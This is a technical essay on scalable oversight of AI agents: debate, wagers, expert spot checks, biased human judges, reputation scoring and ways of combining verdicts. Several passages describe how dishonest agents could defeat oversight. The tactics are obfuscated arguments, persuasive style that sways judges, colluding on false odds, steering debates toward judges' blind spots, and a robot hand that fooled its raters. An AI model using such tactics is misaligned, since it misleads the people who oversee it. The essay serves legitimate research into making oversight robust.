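"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. Each agent picks the objection it thinks will win, so the debate covers only one of a very large number of possible lines of argument.

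Counting shows the saving most clearly. Suppose agent 2 says that a log of about a million lines contains 312 errors from before the update, and agent 3 says that this is wrong. Agent 2 must give a number for each half of the log. If the total is wrong and the two numbers add up to it, at least one of them is wrong too, and agent 3 picks that half. After twenty such steps they disagree about a single line, so the engineer only has to do some addition and read that line. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

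Irving and colleagues also show that, in theory, a judge who can check a single agent's answer in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time can settle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. They call this an analogy, since real judges and debaters differ from those in the theory.

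Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds in the log example, where a false total forces agent 2 to give a false number at every step and agent 3 only has to point to it. But the debate can only show what the log records. If agent 2's clock was slow, the engineer will confirm a line marked 08:50 and the conclusion will still be wrong, unless agent 3 thinks to question the clock. In the TIDE puzzles, an honest agent had no way to refute the lie.

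A liar can also make refutation difficult. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which the agent with the wrong answer builds an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't give a short rebuttal. The honest agent may be sure that the argument contains a mistake but unable to find it. Another problem is that the original theory let the honest agent run an exponential number of computing steps, which no real agent could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

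Debate works poorly when a conclusion depends on several weak pieces of evidence. Refuting one step invalidates a proof, but if five weak witnesses support a conclusion, discrediting one leaves the other four. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They say this needs testing because people find such arguments hard to judge.

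Their own experiment used a program as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, which is a good reason to make agents state their claims before they argue. However, the agents in this experiment could not fake a pixel, whereas an agent arguing in words can easily make up a sentence.

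Debates between people have given mixed results. In early experiments on questions about a short story, one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found an improvement with longer debates, judges who could not read the story, and debaters who quoted from it and answered the judges' questions. A team can check whether its own debates are settling questions by asking the expert for her opinion after each statement and seeing whether she is still changing her mind at the end.

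### Betting on the expert's verdict

Debate shortens each dispute, but the expert still has to hear it. In Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, any agent can challenge another's proposed action, and the proposer compensates a successful challenger. To save the judge's time, agents bet on what the judge would conclude after hearing their arguments. Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2020, first written in 2014) works out how such betting could be done.

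Suppose agents 2 and 3 disagree, and each estimates that it has a 75% chance of convincing the engineer. At those odds, each will stake 60 points to win 30. The engineer accepts both bets and hears the argument. The loser gives her 60 points and she gives the winner 30, so she keeps 30 whichever side she takes. If a point represents a minute of her attention, those 30 points cover half an hour.

If agent 2 instead gives itself a 75% chance and agent 3 gives itself 25%, they agree about what the human expert would decide. She can take 75% as her estimate without hearing either of them. The agents can also bet on each step of a long argument, and she hears only the steps on which their odds are far apart. Agents have a reason to settle disagreements themselves, since she gains points from any that reach her. To limit the effect of luck, Christiano suggests limiting each bet to about 1/√N of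 all the points when there are N similar claims, which is a tenth for 100 claims.

Agents that share an error will not bet against one another, so this scheme misses shared errors, as do other checks that rely on disagreement. Agents could also collude by agreeing on false odds, and *Delegating to a mixed crowd* recognises collusion as a serious concern when agents care only about points. More fundamentally, the agents are predicting the engineer's opinion, so if they expect her to be wrong, they can expect to lose points by betting on the truth.

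### Predicting reviewers' answers to each step

Another proposal is to split an argument into steps small enough for a person to judge one at a time. Each step states its assumptions and its conclusion, and a reviewer says whether the conclusion follows. Reviewers ideally don't know what the whole argument is about, so their opinion of its conclusion can't influence them. Models predict how reviewers would answer, and people review only a sample of steps to test the predictions. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest training a model to predict the judge's decisions, since people may not have time to judge every debate.

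The predicted answers determine the argument's score. To test the scoring rule, the designer asks an agent for the best argument it can make for a claim, then the best it can make against it. If both score highly, the rule can't separate good arguments from persuasive ones, and the designer should tighten it. If they don't both score highly, the rule may still fail to do this, because it could consistently favour the same false conclusion.

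Small chances of error add up, as they do in arguments that need many premises. If 100 independent steps are each 99% reliable, they will all be right only 37% of the time. The proposal is also meant for hypothetical systems much more capable than people, and it assumes that they can predict reviewers accurately. For a present-day team, the most useful part is probably the test with opposite conclusions, which requires no expert time.

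### What an expert check costs and catches

The arithmetic for spot checks depends on an expert recognising every false claim she sees. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long answers to difficult questions, had experts mark the errors, and in several subjects measured how well other experts could find them.

One set contains a language model's answers to medical exam questions, chosen so that most were wrong. The clinicians who annotated them could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. At that rate, 20 checks take nearly 10 hours and 59 take more than 28 hours. Recchia and colleagues did not measure how well people judge two of their science and mathematics sets, because further experts were too expensive and hard to find.

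| Material | Checker | Flawed items caught | Sound items passed | Flawed items where the checker named the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | One clinician | 44.4% | 91.9% | 34.4% |
| Surgery arguments, by sentence | Vote of three clinicians | 89.7% | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | One lawyer | 81.6% | 96.4% | 58.7% |
| Short programs | One programmer | 97.8% | 99.1% | not measured |

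The clinicians' overall accuracy on the exam answers was 57.7%. Calling every answer flawed would have scored 72%, although the clinicians had no reason to do that unless they knew how many were flawed. The questions were also hard to settle. Recchia and colleagues excluded 97 of the original 319 because neither annotator had chosen the answer in the official key. The figures for surgery and law make performance look better than it was, because they leave out sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed, about a fifth of the total. For the last column, a language model decided whether two people had described the same error, which adds some inaccuracy to those figures.

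A model can sometimes check answers better than an expert. The early-2025 model o3-mini caught 78.1% of the flawed exam answers and passed all the sound ones. It may have had an advantage if its training data included these published questions.

Missed errors make spot checks much less informative. If an expert catches 44.4% of false claims and 5% of a source's claims are false, each check has only a 2.2% chance of finding one. Twenty checks then have a 36% chance of finding at least one false claim, compared with 64% if the expert missed none. A 95% chance requires 134 checks instead of 59. At 29 minutes each, 134 checks would take about 65 hours.

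Experts found it especially hard to explain what was wrong with a bad argument for a true conclusion. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments with correct conclusions about whether a program worked but faulty reasons. Two programmers named the same fault in only 26.4% of them. Such faults matter in an investigation because others may reuse the reasons. An engineer who knows that the update caused the failure may approve argument P without noticing that one of its premises is false.

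### Returning the verdict to the system

A verdict should settle only the claim that the expert examined. If the engineer finds that agent 2's clock was forty minutes slow, she has settled that the 08:50 time is wrong, but not whether the update caused the failure. The record should include what she examined and what she concluded, and "can't tell" should be an allowed conclusion. The team can then reopen whatever depended on the 08:50 time.

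When an expert finds a claim wrong, the source that made it should lose reputation on that subject. Agents that only passed the claim on should not lose reputation for the original error, such as misreading a log, though they may deserve a lower score for how well they check claims before repeating them. An agent that challenged the claim and gave a correct reason should gain credit as a critic.

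A source's reputation score also depends on how the team chose which claims to check. In the example with 200 claims, 5% were false overall, but 20% of the disputed ones were. If all the claims came from one source, twenty checks on disputed claims would find about 16 true and 4 false, for a Beta score of 17/22 = 0.77. Twenty random checks would find about 19 true and 1 false, for a score of 20/22 = 0.91. The lower score would make the source look far less reliable than it is. The team should therefore compute general reputations from random checks, and use checks on disputed claims to correct those claims or to score sources on disputed questions only.

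A verdict should also count for less when the expert is often wrong. Suppose 5% of claims are false and an expert says that one of them is flawed. With the programmers' accuracy, the probability that the claim is false is 85%. With the clinicians' accuracy on exam answers, it is only 22%, because they would reject more sound claims than false ones. The record-keeper can then add 0.22 to the source's count of incorrect claims and 0.78 to its count of correct ones, instead of counting a whole error. This accounts for random mistakes, but not for experts who err in the same direction every time.

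### Appeals

Experts make mistakes, so a source needs some way to contest a verdict. But each appeal takes up expert time, which the team was trying to save, and unlimited appeals favour sources that keep appealing. If each appeal has an independent 10% chance of wrongly overturning a correct verdict, a source that can appeal five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

Requiring new evidence prevents most of this. Agent 2 could not appeal by repeating that its clock was right, but it could submit a record showing that someone reset the clock between the failure and the engineer's visit. An appeal could then work as follows.

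1. The agent names the verdict and submits evidence that the expert did not see, or points to a specific mistake in how she read the evidence.
2. Another agent checks that the evidence is new and would change the verdict if it were genuine.
3. A different expert examines the old and new evidence without knowing the first verdict.
4. If the verdict changes, the team restores the claim, reverses the changes to reputations and reopens any conclusion that relied on the first verdict.

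The agent in step 2 should not judge whether the evidence is genuine, because it could block an appeal that only an expert can assess. A small deposit in points would discourage hopeless appeals. The team should return the deposit whenever the evidence is new and relevant, even if the appeal fails, because otherwise an agent with few points could not risk trying to correct an expert's mistake. Until the second expert has decided, the operators should treat the claim as unsettled and put off any action they can't undo.

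## How human judges err, and what their errors do to reputations

A second expert can correct the first only if she doesn't make the same mistake. An engineer who has seen many bad updates may blame the latest update for every failure, and so may the colleague who hears the appeal. This is a *systematic error*: it recurs in the same direction, so more verdicts of the same kind don't average it out. It also affects the reputation of every source whose claims the engineer has marked.

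### What unbiased feedback assumes

A designer who computes reputations from human verdicts, and treats those verdicts as unbiased, makes three assumptions about the expert's mistakes.

- They are random and follow no pattern.
- They are equally likely whatever the claim says and whoever makes it.
- They do not become more or less likely because of how the agents argue.

Suppose all of this holds and the expert errs with probability e on yes-or-no claims. She marks a source right when both of them are right or both are wrong. A source that is right with probability p therefore gets a favourable mark with probability

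p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

As long as e is below 0.5, the chance of a favourable mark rises with p, so better sources get better scores on average. If e is 0.2, a source that is right 90% of the time gets favourable marks 74% of the time, and one that is right 72% of the time gets them 63% of the time. The errors narrow the gap between the sources but don't change their order. A record-keeper who knows e can recover a source's accuracy from its average score by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e. For the first source, this gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

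Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed the problems of training models to produce outputs that people rate highly. They warned that feedback on hard tasks is typically biased in unknown ways, that different raters can make the same mistakes, and that models can exploit the difference between what is good and what people approve of. In one of their examples, people used flat images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Adding more raters would not have caught the error, because they would have seen the same images.

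### When presentation changes the verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way agents argue affects people's verdicts. In each debate, two language models argued about one of four detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Human judges read the six speeches but not the story. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as being impressed by length or technical language. They did this equally often for true and false accusations, and kept the facts of the story the same.

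Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Accuracy barely changed. Calculated from the paper's breakdowns, it was 51.5% for the rewritten debates and 51.4% for the unaltered ones, where guessing would give 50%.

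These results are compatible because the rewriting helped the true side as often as the false one. A team that monitored only its judges' average accuracy would therefore have missed the effect. In an investigation, rewriting might help one side more than the other, since an agent with weak evidence has more reason to rely on style.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other, so the speeches they tested had already been selected for persuading models. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, and 70.8% of them chose the first speaker. When the first speaker had the rewritten speeches, 66.9% chose that side, and when the second speaker had them, 49.7% did. Compared with the unaltered debates, rewriting clearly helped only the second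 speaker.

The researchers could analyse the reasons 242 participants gave for their choice, and none of the main types of reasoning protected them against the rewriting. Those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But in rewritten debates they chose the rewritten side 69% of the time, slightly more often than the 62% for everyone who gave reasons. Their higher accuracy may also be partly due to which stories they judged, because only three of these 56 people had judged either of the two hardest ones. People who pointed out contradictions chose the rewritten side in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to show that looking for contradictions helps.

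The most confident participants were right less than half the time, and those with experience of judging debates were no more accurate than others. The 88 people who afterwards correctly identified which side had been rewritten had chosen that side less often than other participants (48% against 63%), but they were hardly more accurate (52% against 51%). Some of them may have called that side biased because they had already decided against it.

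Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% of the time, compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but there were only four stories and each had a fixed order, so the difference could equally come from some mysteries being harder than others.

The detective study contradicts the assumption that judges' errors don't depend on how agents argue, and reputations based on such verdicts would mostly measure style. With an error rate of 48.5%, a source that is right 90% of the time would get favourable marks only 1.2 percentage points more often than one that guesses, while a favoured style adds 8.6 points. Most claims should be easier to judge, because Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspects whom readers of the stories had most often thought guilty. An engineer reading a server log, for example, should do much better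 than the study's 51.5% accuracy.

### When the judge knows the model's answer

Judges in the detective study had no reason to trust one debater more than the other, but an expert who reviews an agent's claims often knows that the agent is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* by telling people that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

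In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned a model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model was right on three of every four questions, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but an analysis not planned in advance found that it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

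In the second study, people had more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants scored 74% without the list and 73% with it.

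Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This still happened in the second part of the study, when the researchers offered $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two scored 50% and 58%. The group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so this is only a hint that GPT-4's answers kept the best participants from scoring higher.

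Participants who saw GPT-4's answers without the list seem to have mostly missed the same questions, as they would if they were following GPT-4. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. If each participant had independently had a 26% chance of missing each question, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points.

This contradicts the assumptions that errors are random and independent of the claim. A judge who accepts every claim from a source that is right 75% of the time is wrong only 25% of the time, but her errors are all on false claims, which she is there to catch. She would also give the source a perfect record.

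A judge's general trust in AI can have a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-generated labels on tables of emissions data. Those with a favourable view of AI left more errors in place, while those with a less favourable view made more unnecessary corrections but were more accurate overall. Two judges with different views of AI could therefore give the same agent different records.

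### A source that shares the expert's errors

Suppose the engineer marks 100 yes-or-no claims about what caused various failures. She gets 80 right. The other 20 concern failures that happened to follow an update, and she wrongly blames the update for all 20.

Source X is right on 72 of the 80 claims and 18 of the 20, or 90% of each group. Source Y gives the same answers as X on the 80 but blames the update in all 20 of the others. The engineer marks X right on the 72 and on the two claims where X also wrongly blames the update, and she marks Y right on the same 72 and on all 20.

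| | Source X | Source Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it gets right | 90 | 72 |
| Claims the engineer marks right | 74 | 92 |
| Beta score | 75/102 = 0.74 | 93/102 = 0.91 |
| Average Beta score if she instead erred on 20% of claims at random | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Y gets a better score than X despite making 18 fewer correct claims. X's score is the same in both bottom rows, so an auditor who saw only X's record could not tell whether the engineer's errors were random.

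A longer record would make the team more certain of the wrong ranking. After 1,000 claims in the same proportions, X would score 0.74 and Y 0.92, with much less statistical uncertainty about either score.

Y could have the same reputation as X even if it were right on only 54 of the 80 ordinary claims. The engineer would mark 74 answers right for each source, although Y would be right on 54 of all 100 claims and X on 90.

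Y may also be honest. It may have learned about servers from the same manuals as the engineer, and may believe that updates cause the failures that follow them.

### How the error reinforces itself

X and Y disagree on 18 claims, and X is right on all of them. If the team uses their reputations to settle these disputes, the error spreads in four steps.

1. Y wins. If the team weights each source by the logarithm of its odds of being right, Y's weight is 2.34 and X's is 1.02, so it would take three sources like X to outvote one like Y. If the team instead halves a source's weight after each error, Y outweighs X by a factor of more than 260,000.
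2. The team accepts Y's answers and compares new claims with them. When X next says that an update was not to blame, it contradicts what the team believes, and it loses credibility in the belief check as well.
3. The team asks the engineer about the claims on which X and Y disagree, and she sides with Y. If she reviews only those 18 claims, X scores 1/20 = 0.05 and Y scores 19/20 = 0.95.
4. The designer replaces low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones. Eventually no agent disputes the engineer's mistake, and a team that sends her only disputed claims stops asking about it.

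Training can have the same effect as replacing agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training on human feedback pushes AI-generated research towards whatever looks correct to human judges. On tasks where people's judgement is systematically flawed, the remaining errors are then likely to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

Agents that choose which questions reach the engineer can also make her errors matter more. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that come out of a debate between trained agents. Suppose the engineer is wrong about one ordinary question in a hundred. A debater that can steer the argument may end every debate on a question she gets wrong, so her 99% accuracy doesn't protect the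 team. The risk is greatest when the agents have reduced a long dispute to a single claim, because her verdict on that claim then decides the whole dispute.

Checking Y against more of the engineer's verdicts won't expose the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about models that learn to predict human ratings. Developers usually test such a model on ratings they held back from training, but if those come from the same group of raters, the test cannot reveal a bias that the group shares. Similarly, an auditor who compared Y with another 100 of the engineer's verdicts would see agreement on about 92 and conclude that Y was excellent.

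### When an expert is better than no check

For X and Y, whether a fallible expert is better than none depends on the pattern of her errors. Suppose the team accepts whatever X and Y agree on. On the other 18 claims, it follows the source with the higher score, or tosses a coin if it has no scores.

| How the team decides | Correct conclusions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No scores, so a coin toss settles disputes | 81 on average |
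| Scores from an expert who errs on 20% of claims at random | 90, almost always |
| Scores from an expert who always errs on the same 20 | 72 |
| The second expert's own verdict on every claim | 80 |

An expert whose errors are random adds nine correct conclusions, while one who always makes the same errors removes nine, even though both are right 80% of the time. The second expert's own verdicts would be more accurate than Y's claims, of which 72 are correct, but less accurate than X's, of which 90 are correct. Letting her overrule the sources therefore helps only if they are less accurate than she is, and the team can't learn whether they are from scores that she produced.

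People can overcome some of their systematic errors when they hear both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of a language model raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single model that argued for one answer did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

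This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate enough to base reputations on. The study collected 507 judgements across five conditions, and with roughly a hundred people reading these debates, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The debaters also did not use the deliberately misleading styles from the detective study. The two studies also found different results for confident judges. When Carro and colleagues pooled their debate and group-discussion participants, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, whereas the most confident judges of the detective debates did no better than chance.

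An expert adds most when she has information that the agents lack. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. A simple explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which requires no skill at spotting the model's errors. The engineer has a similar advantage when she can read the clock on agent 2's machine in person. Recchia and colleagues warn that this advantage shrinks as models acquire more of people's knowledge.

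There is also a much stronger case for relying on experts when they find out whether they were right. An engineer who blames an update can undo it and see whether the service recovers. If she does this for 20 failures and the service never recovers, she has good reason to doubt her rule, and the team can reverse the marks she gave X. But the feedback has to be informative. If the failures usually end by themselves within the hour, the service will recover soon after she undoes the update, and she will become more confident in a false rule. A lawyer who interprets a disputed contract clause may never get any feedback except other experts' opinions.

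Asking the engineer to judge the same claims twice will not reveal a systematic error either. If she erred on a random 20% each time, she would contradict herself on about 32% of the claims, and the team would know to be careful. If she always errs on the same 20%, she will never contradict herself, and the team may well consider her more reliable.

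## Combining human verdicts when judges share biases

A team that doubts one engineer's verdicts might ask three engineers and follow the majority. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. If each engineer is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35% for the majority, which is worse than asking one engineer.

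### Why a larger panel may not help

If independent judges are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, but it approaches zero if they are each right less than half the time. With eleven judges, individual accuracy of 70% gives a majority accuracy of 92%, and individual accuracy of 40% gives 25%. Results like this are called jury theorems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the first to Condorcet in 1785.

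Judges can be accurate on average and still be wrong about most claims of one kind. Suppose 80% of claims are ordinary, and every engineer judges 95% of them correctly. The other 20% concern failures that followed an update, and every engineer judges only 20% of those correctly.

| Judges voting | Right on ordinary claims | Right on failures after an update | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 80% |
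| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 1.2% | 80.2% |

If each engineer's 20% error rate had been the same for every claim, a panel of three would have reached 90% accuracy. Here, a panel of three is only 1.5 points more accurate than a single engineer, and expanding it to eleven loses most of that gain. The larger panel is also more misleading, because its wrong verdicts have wide margins, and an auditor would naturally take a nine-to-two vote as strong evidence.

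Even trained judges show anchoring and hindsight bias, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite. Panels of language models also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three models repeated another judge's confident mistake in 82 of 83 cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent.

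### Estimating each judge's error rates

A plain vote also gives a careless judge as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 that the team can estimate the judges' error rates from their agreements alone, even if it has no settled claims to test them on. For yes-or-no claims, their model gives each judge one error rate on true claims and another on false ones. A program can fit the model in four steps.

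1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with the guesses.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, which gives more weight to the judges who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy even when nobody knows the truth. A simpler case, in which each judge has a single accuracy p, shows how. Let c = 2p − 1, so that c is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. If two judges err independently, the share of claims on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their values of c.

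Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The differences are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then

c_A² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64,

so c_A is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

The equations have a second solution, in which every c is negative and the judges are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Both solutions produce the same agreements. To choose between them, the team has to assume that judges are usually better than chance, but a shared bias makes this assumption false for some kinds of claim.

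The model can handle a bias that only one judge has. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, for example, caught 44.4% of flawed exam answers and passed 91.9% of sound ones. If a judge with those rates calls an answer flawed, the odds that it is flawed are multiplied by 0.444/0.081 = 5.5. If the judge calls it sound, they are multiplied by 0.556/0.919 = 0.6, a much smaller change. A team that knew these rates would take the judge's objections seriously and give little weight to approvals.

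The result is much worse when judges share an error. Suppose A and B learned from the same manual and wrongly blame the update on the same 20 claims out of 100, while C errs on a random 10%. A and B always agree with each other, and each agrees with C about 74% of the time. The formula gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C 74%. It ranks C last because it counts C's correct disagreements as errors, although C is right 90% of the time and A and B are right 80% of the time.

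Adding claims with known answers would help, because the team could see A and B's mistakes on them. But these claims have to include failures that followed an update, and a team that didn't suspect the bias might not think to include any.

### Choosing the answer that judges underestimated

Sometimes a minority of judges knows better than the majority and also knows it is outnumbered. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) designed a rule for finding the minority's answer in such cases. Each judge gives an answer and predicts what share of the other judges will give each answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which a larger share of judges gave than the judges predicted on average.

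One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large and famous city, so they say yes. The percentages here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose 60% say yes and expect 78% of people to agree with them. The other 40% say no, but they expect 66% to say yes because they realise that most people will make the obvious mistake. The average prediction for yes is

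0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%.

Although 60% said yes, the rule picks "no" because it is surprisingly popular, with 40% of the answers against a prediction of 27%.

The same vote can lead to the opposite verdict. Another of their questions is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Suppose 60% again say yes, but those who say yes expect only 50% to agree, since Columbia isn't especially famous, and those who say no expect 41% to say yes. The average prediction is 46%. The actual yes vote is higher, so the rule picks yes.

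The rule relies on judges being unsure which of two answers is correct. Suppose 40% of people would say no if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 10% would say no if it were. A judge who is unsure predicts a share between 10% and 40%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 40% say no, and the correct answer is more common than judges predicted on average.

For the engineers, this means asking each one what caused the failure and how many colleagues will blame the update. If four out of ten have seen a disk fault imitate a bad update, and they expect the others to miss it, the rule can select the four's answer. If none of the ten has seen it, all of them blame the update and predict that everyone else will too. The rule cannot correct that error, because it only finds knowledge that somebody on the panel already has.

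The rule can also pick a false belief that is more common than people think. Suppose 10% of judges hold a mistaken theory and expect 20% to share it, while the other 90% reject it and expect only 4% to believe it. The average prediction is 5.6%, which is below the actual 10%, so the mistaken theory is surprisingly popular and wins. The derivation rules this out by assuming that all the judges agree about how common each answer would be in each possible world, but members of a small faction may disagree with everyone else about that. The rule also needs a fair number of judges. With three, each judge's answer moves that answer's share by 33 percentage points, so one odd answer can decide the result.

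### Support from raters who usually disagree

When judges fall into camps, the team may be able to cancel out their biases by looking for agreement between the camps. Community Notes, on the social network X, works this way. As Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes it, people write notes that correct a post or add context, and X shows a note with the post if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. The scoring method predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

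μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term accounts for taste. The program gives every rater and every note a position on a scale, f_u and f_n, and raters tend to like notes on their own side of it. The program estimates these positions from the ratings, so nobody has to label which side each rater is on. A note's score is i_n, the part of its support that taste doesn't explain.

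Let 1 mean "helpful" and 0 "unhelpful". Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each rater is at +1 or −1 on the scale.

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Overall support | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90, all in favour | 10, all against | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 50, of whom 70% in favour | 50, of whom 70% in favour | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

Note B scores higher with less support. A thousand more votes for note A from its own side would leave its score at zero.

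If only raters at +1 had seen note A, their ratings could not distinguish a good note from a partisan one, since any values of i_n and f_n that add up to 0.5 would fit. A designer can handle this by penalising large values in the fit, more heavily for i_n than for f_n. If the penalty is proportional to the square of each value and five times as heavy for i_n, the note gets a score of 0.08 until someone from the other side rates it.

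A team could score verdicts this way if some of its engineers tend to blame updates and others hardware. A claim that both groups accept would score well, even if the first group were much larger. But when everyone shares a bias, no raters offset it. If long technical explanations impress all the engineers, claims that come with them get a higher i_n, which the method counts as quality. The method also gives a low score to a true claim that one group stubbornly rejects. And it needs many ratings from each person, so it suits a platform with thousands of raters far better than a panel of three.

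Bots began writing notes on X in the second half of 2025. In December 2025, Forethought reported that these notes needed the same human approval as any others, so a bot's note is shown only if human raters from both sides approve it. The same rule seems sound for agents in an investigation, since writing more claims would not by itself get any of them accepted.

Forethought also proposes training a classifier to predict which notes a broad range of readers will find helpful, so that notes can appear before the ratings come in. Readers' actual reactions would remain the standard. But the classifier would learn any bias the readers share, and a bot that could test drafts against it could learn to exploit that bias. Readers' approval also shows only that they find a note helpful, so someone has to check a sample of approved notes against the facts to know whether they are accurate.

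### What happened when 507 people judged

These methods combine verdicts that judges have already reached, but it might be better to improve the verdicts first. The research agenda in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists as open questions whether weighting raters' answers by confidence, pooling them, or having raters discuss before answering would reduce systematic error. Carro and colleagues tested versions of all three in October 2026.

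They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too fast. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology. For supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they thought such aircraft existed, then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and gave up. People who wrongly believe that nobody ever built such an aircraft will tend to choose the second.

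In the main condition, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements in three short turns, and then chose again. In another condition, they questioned a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

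| | People | Right before | Right after | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The last two columns are the best evidence for debate. Debate corrected 35% of the people who were wrong and misled 11% of those who were right (p = 0.028 for the overall gain, after correction for multiple tests). The adviser changed more minds than debate did (34 of 80 versus 23 of 92), but about equally in both directions, as expected if people were giving in to whatever it argued. The adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

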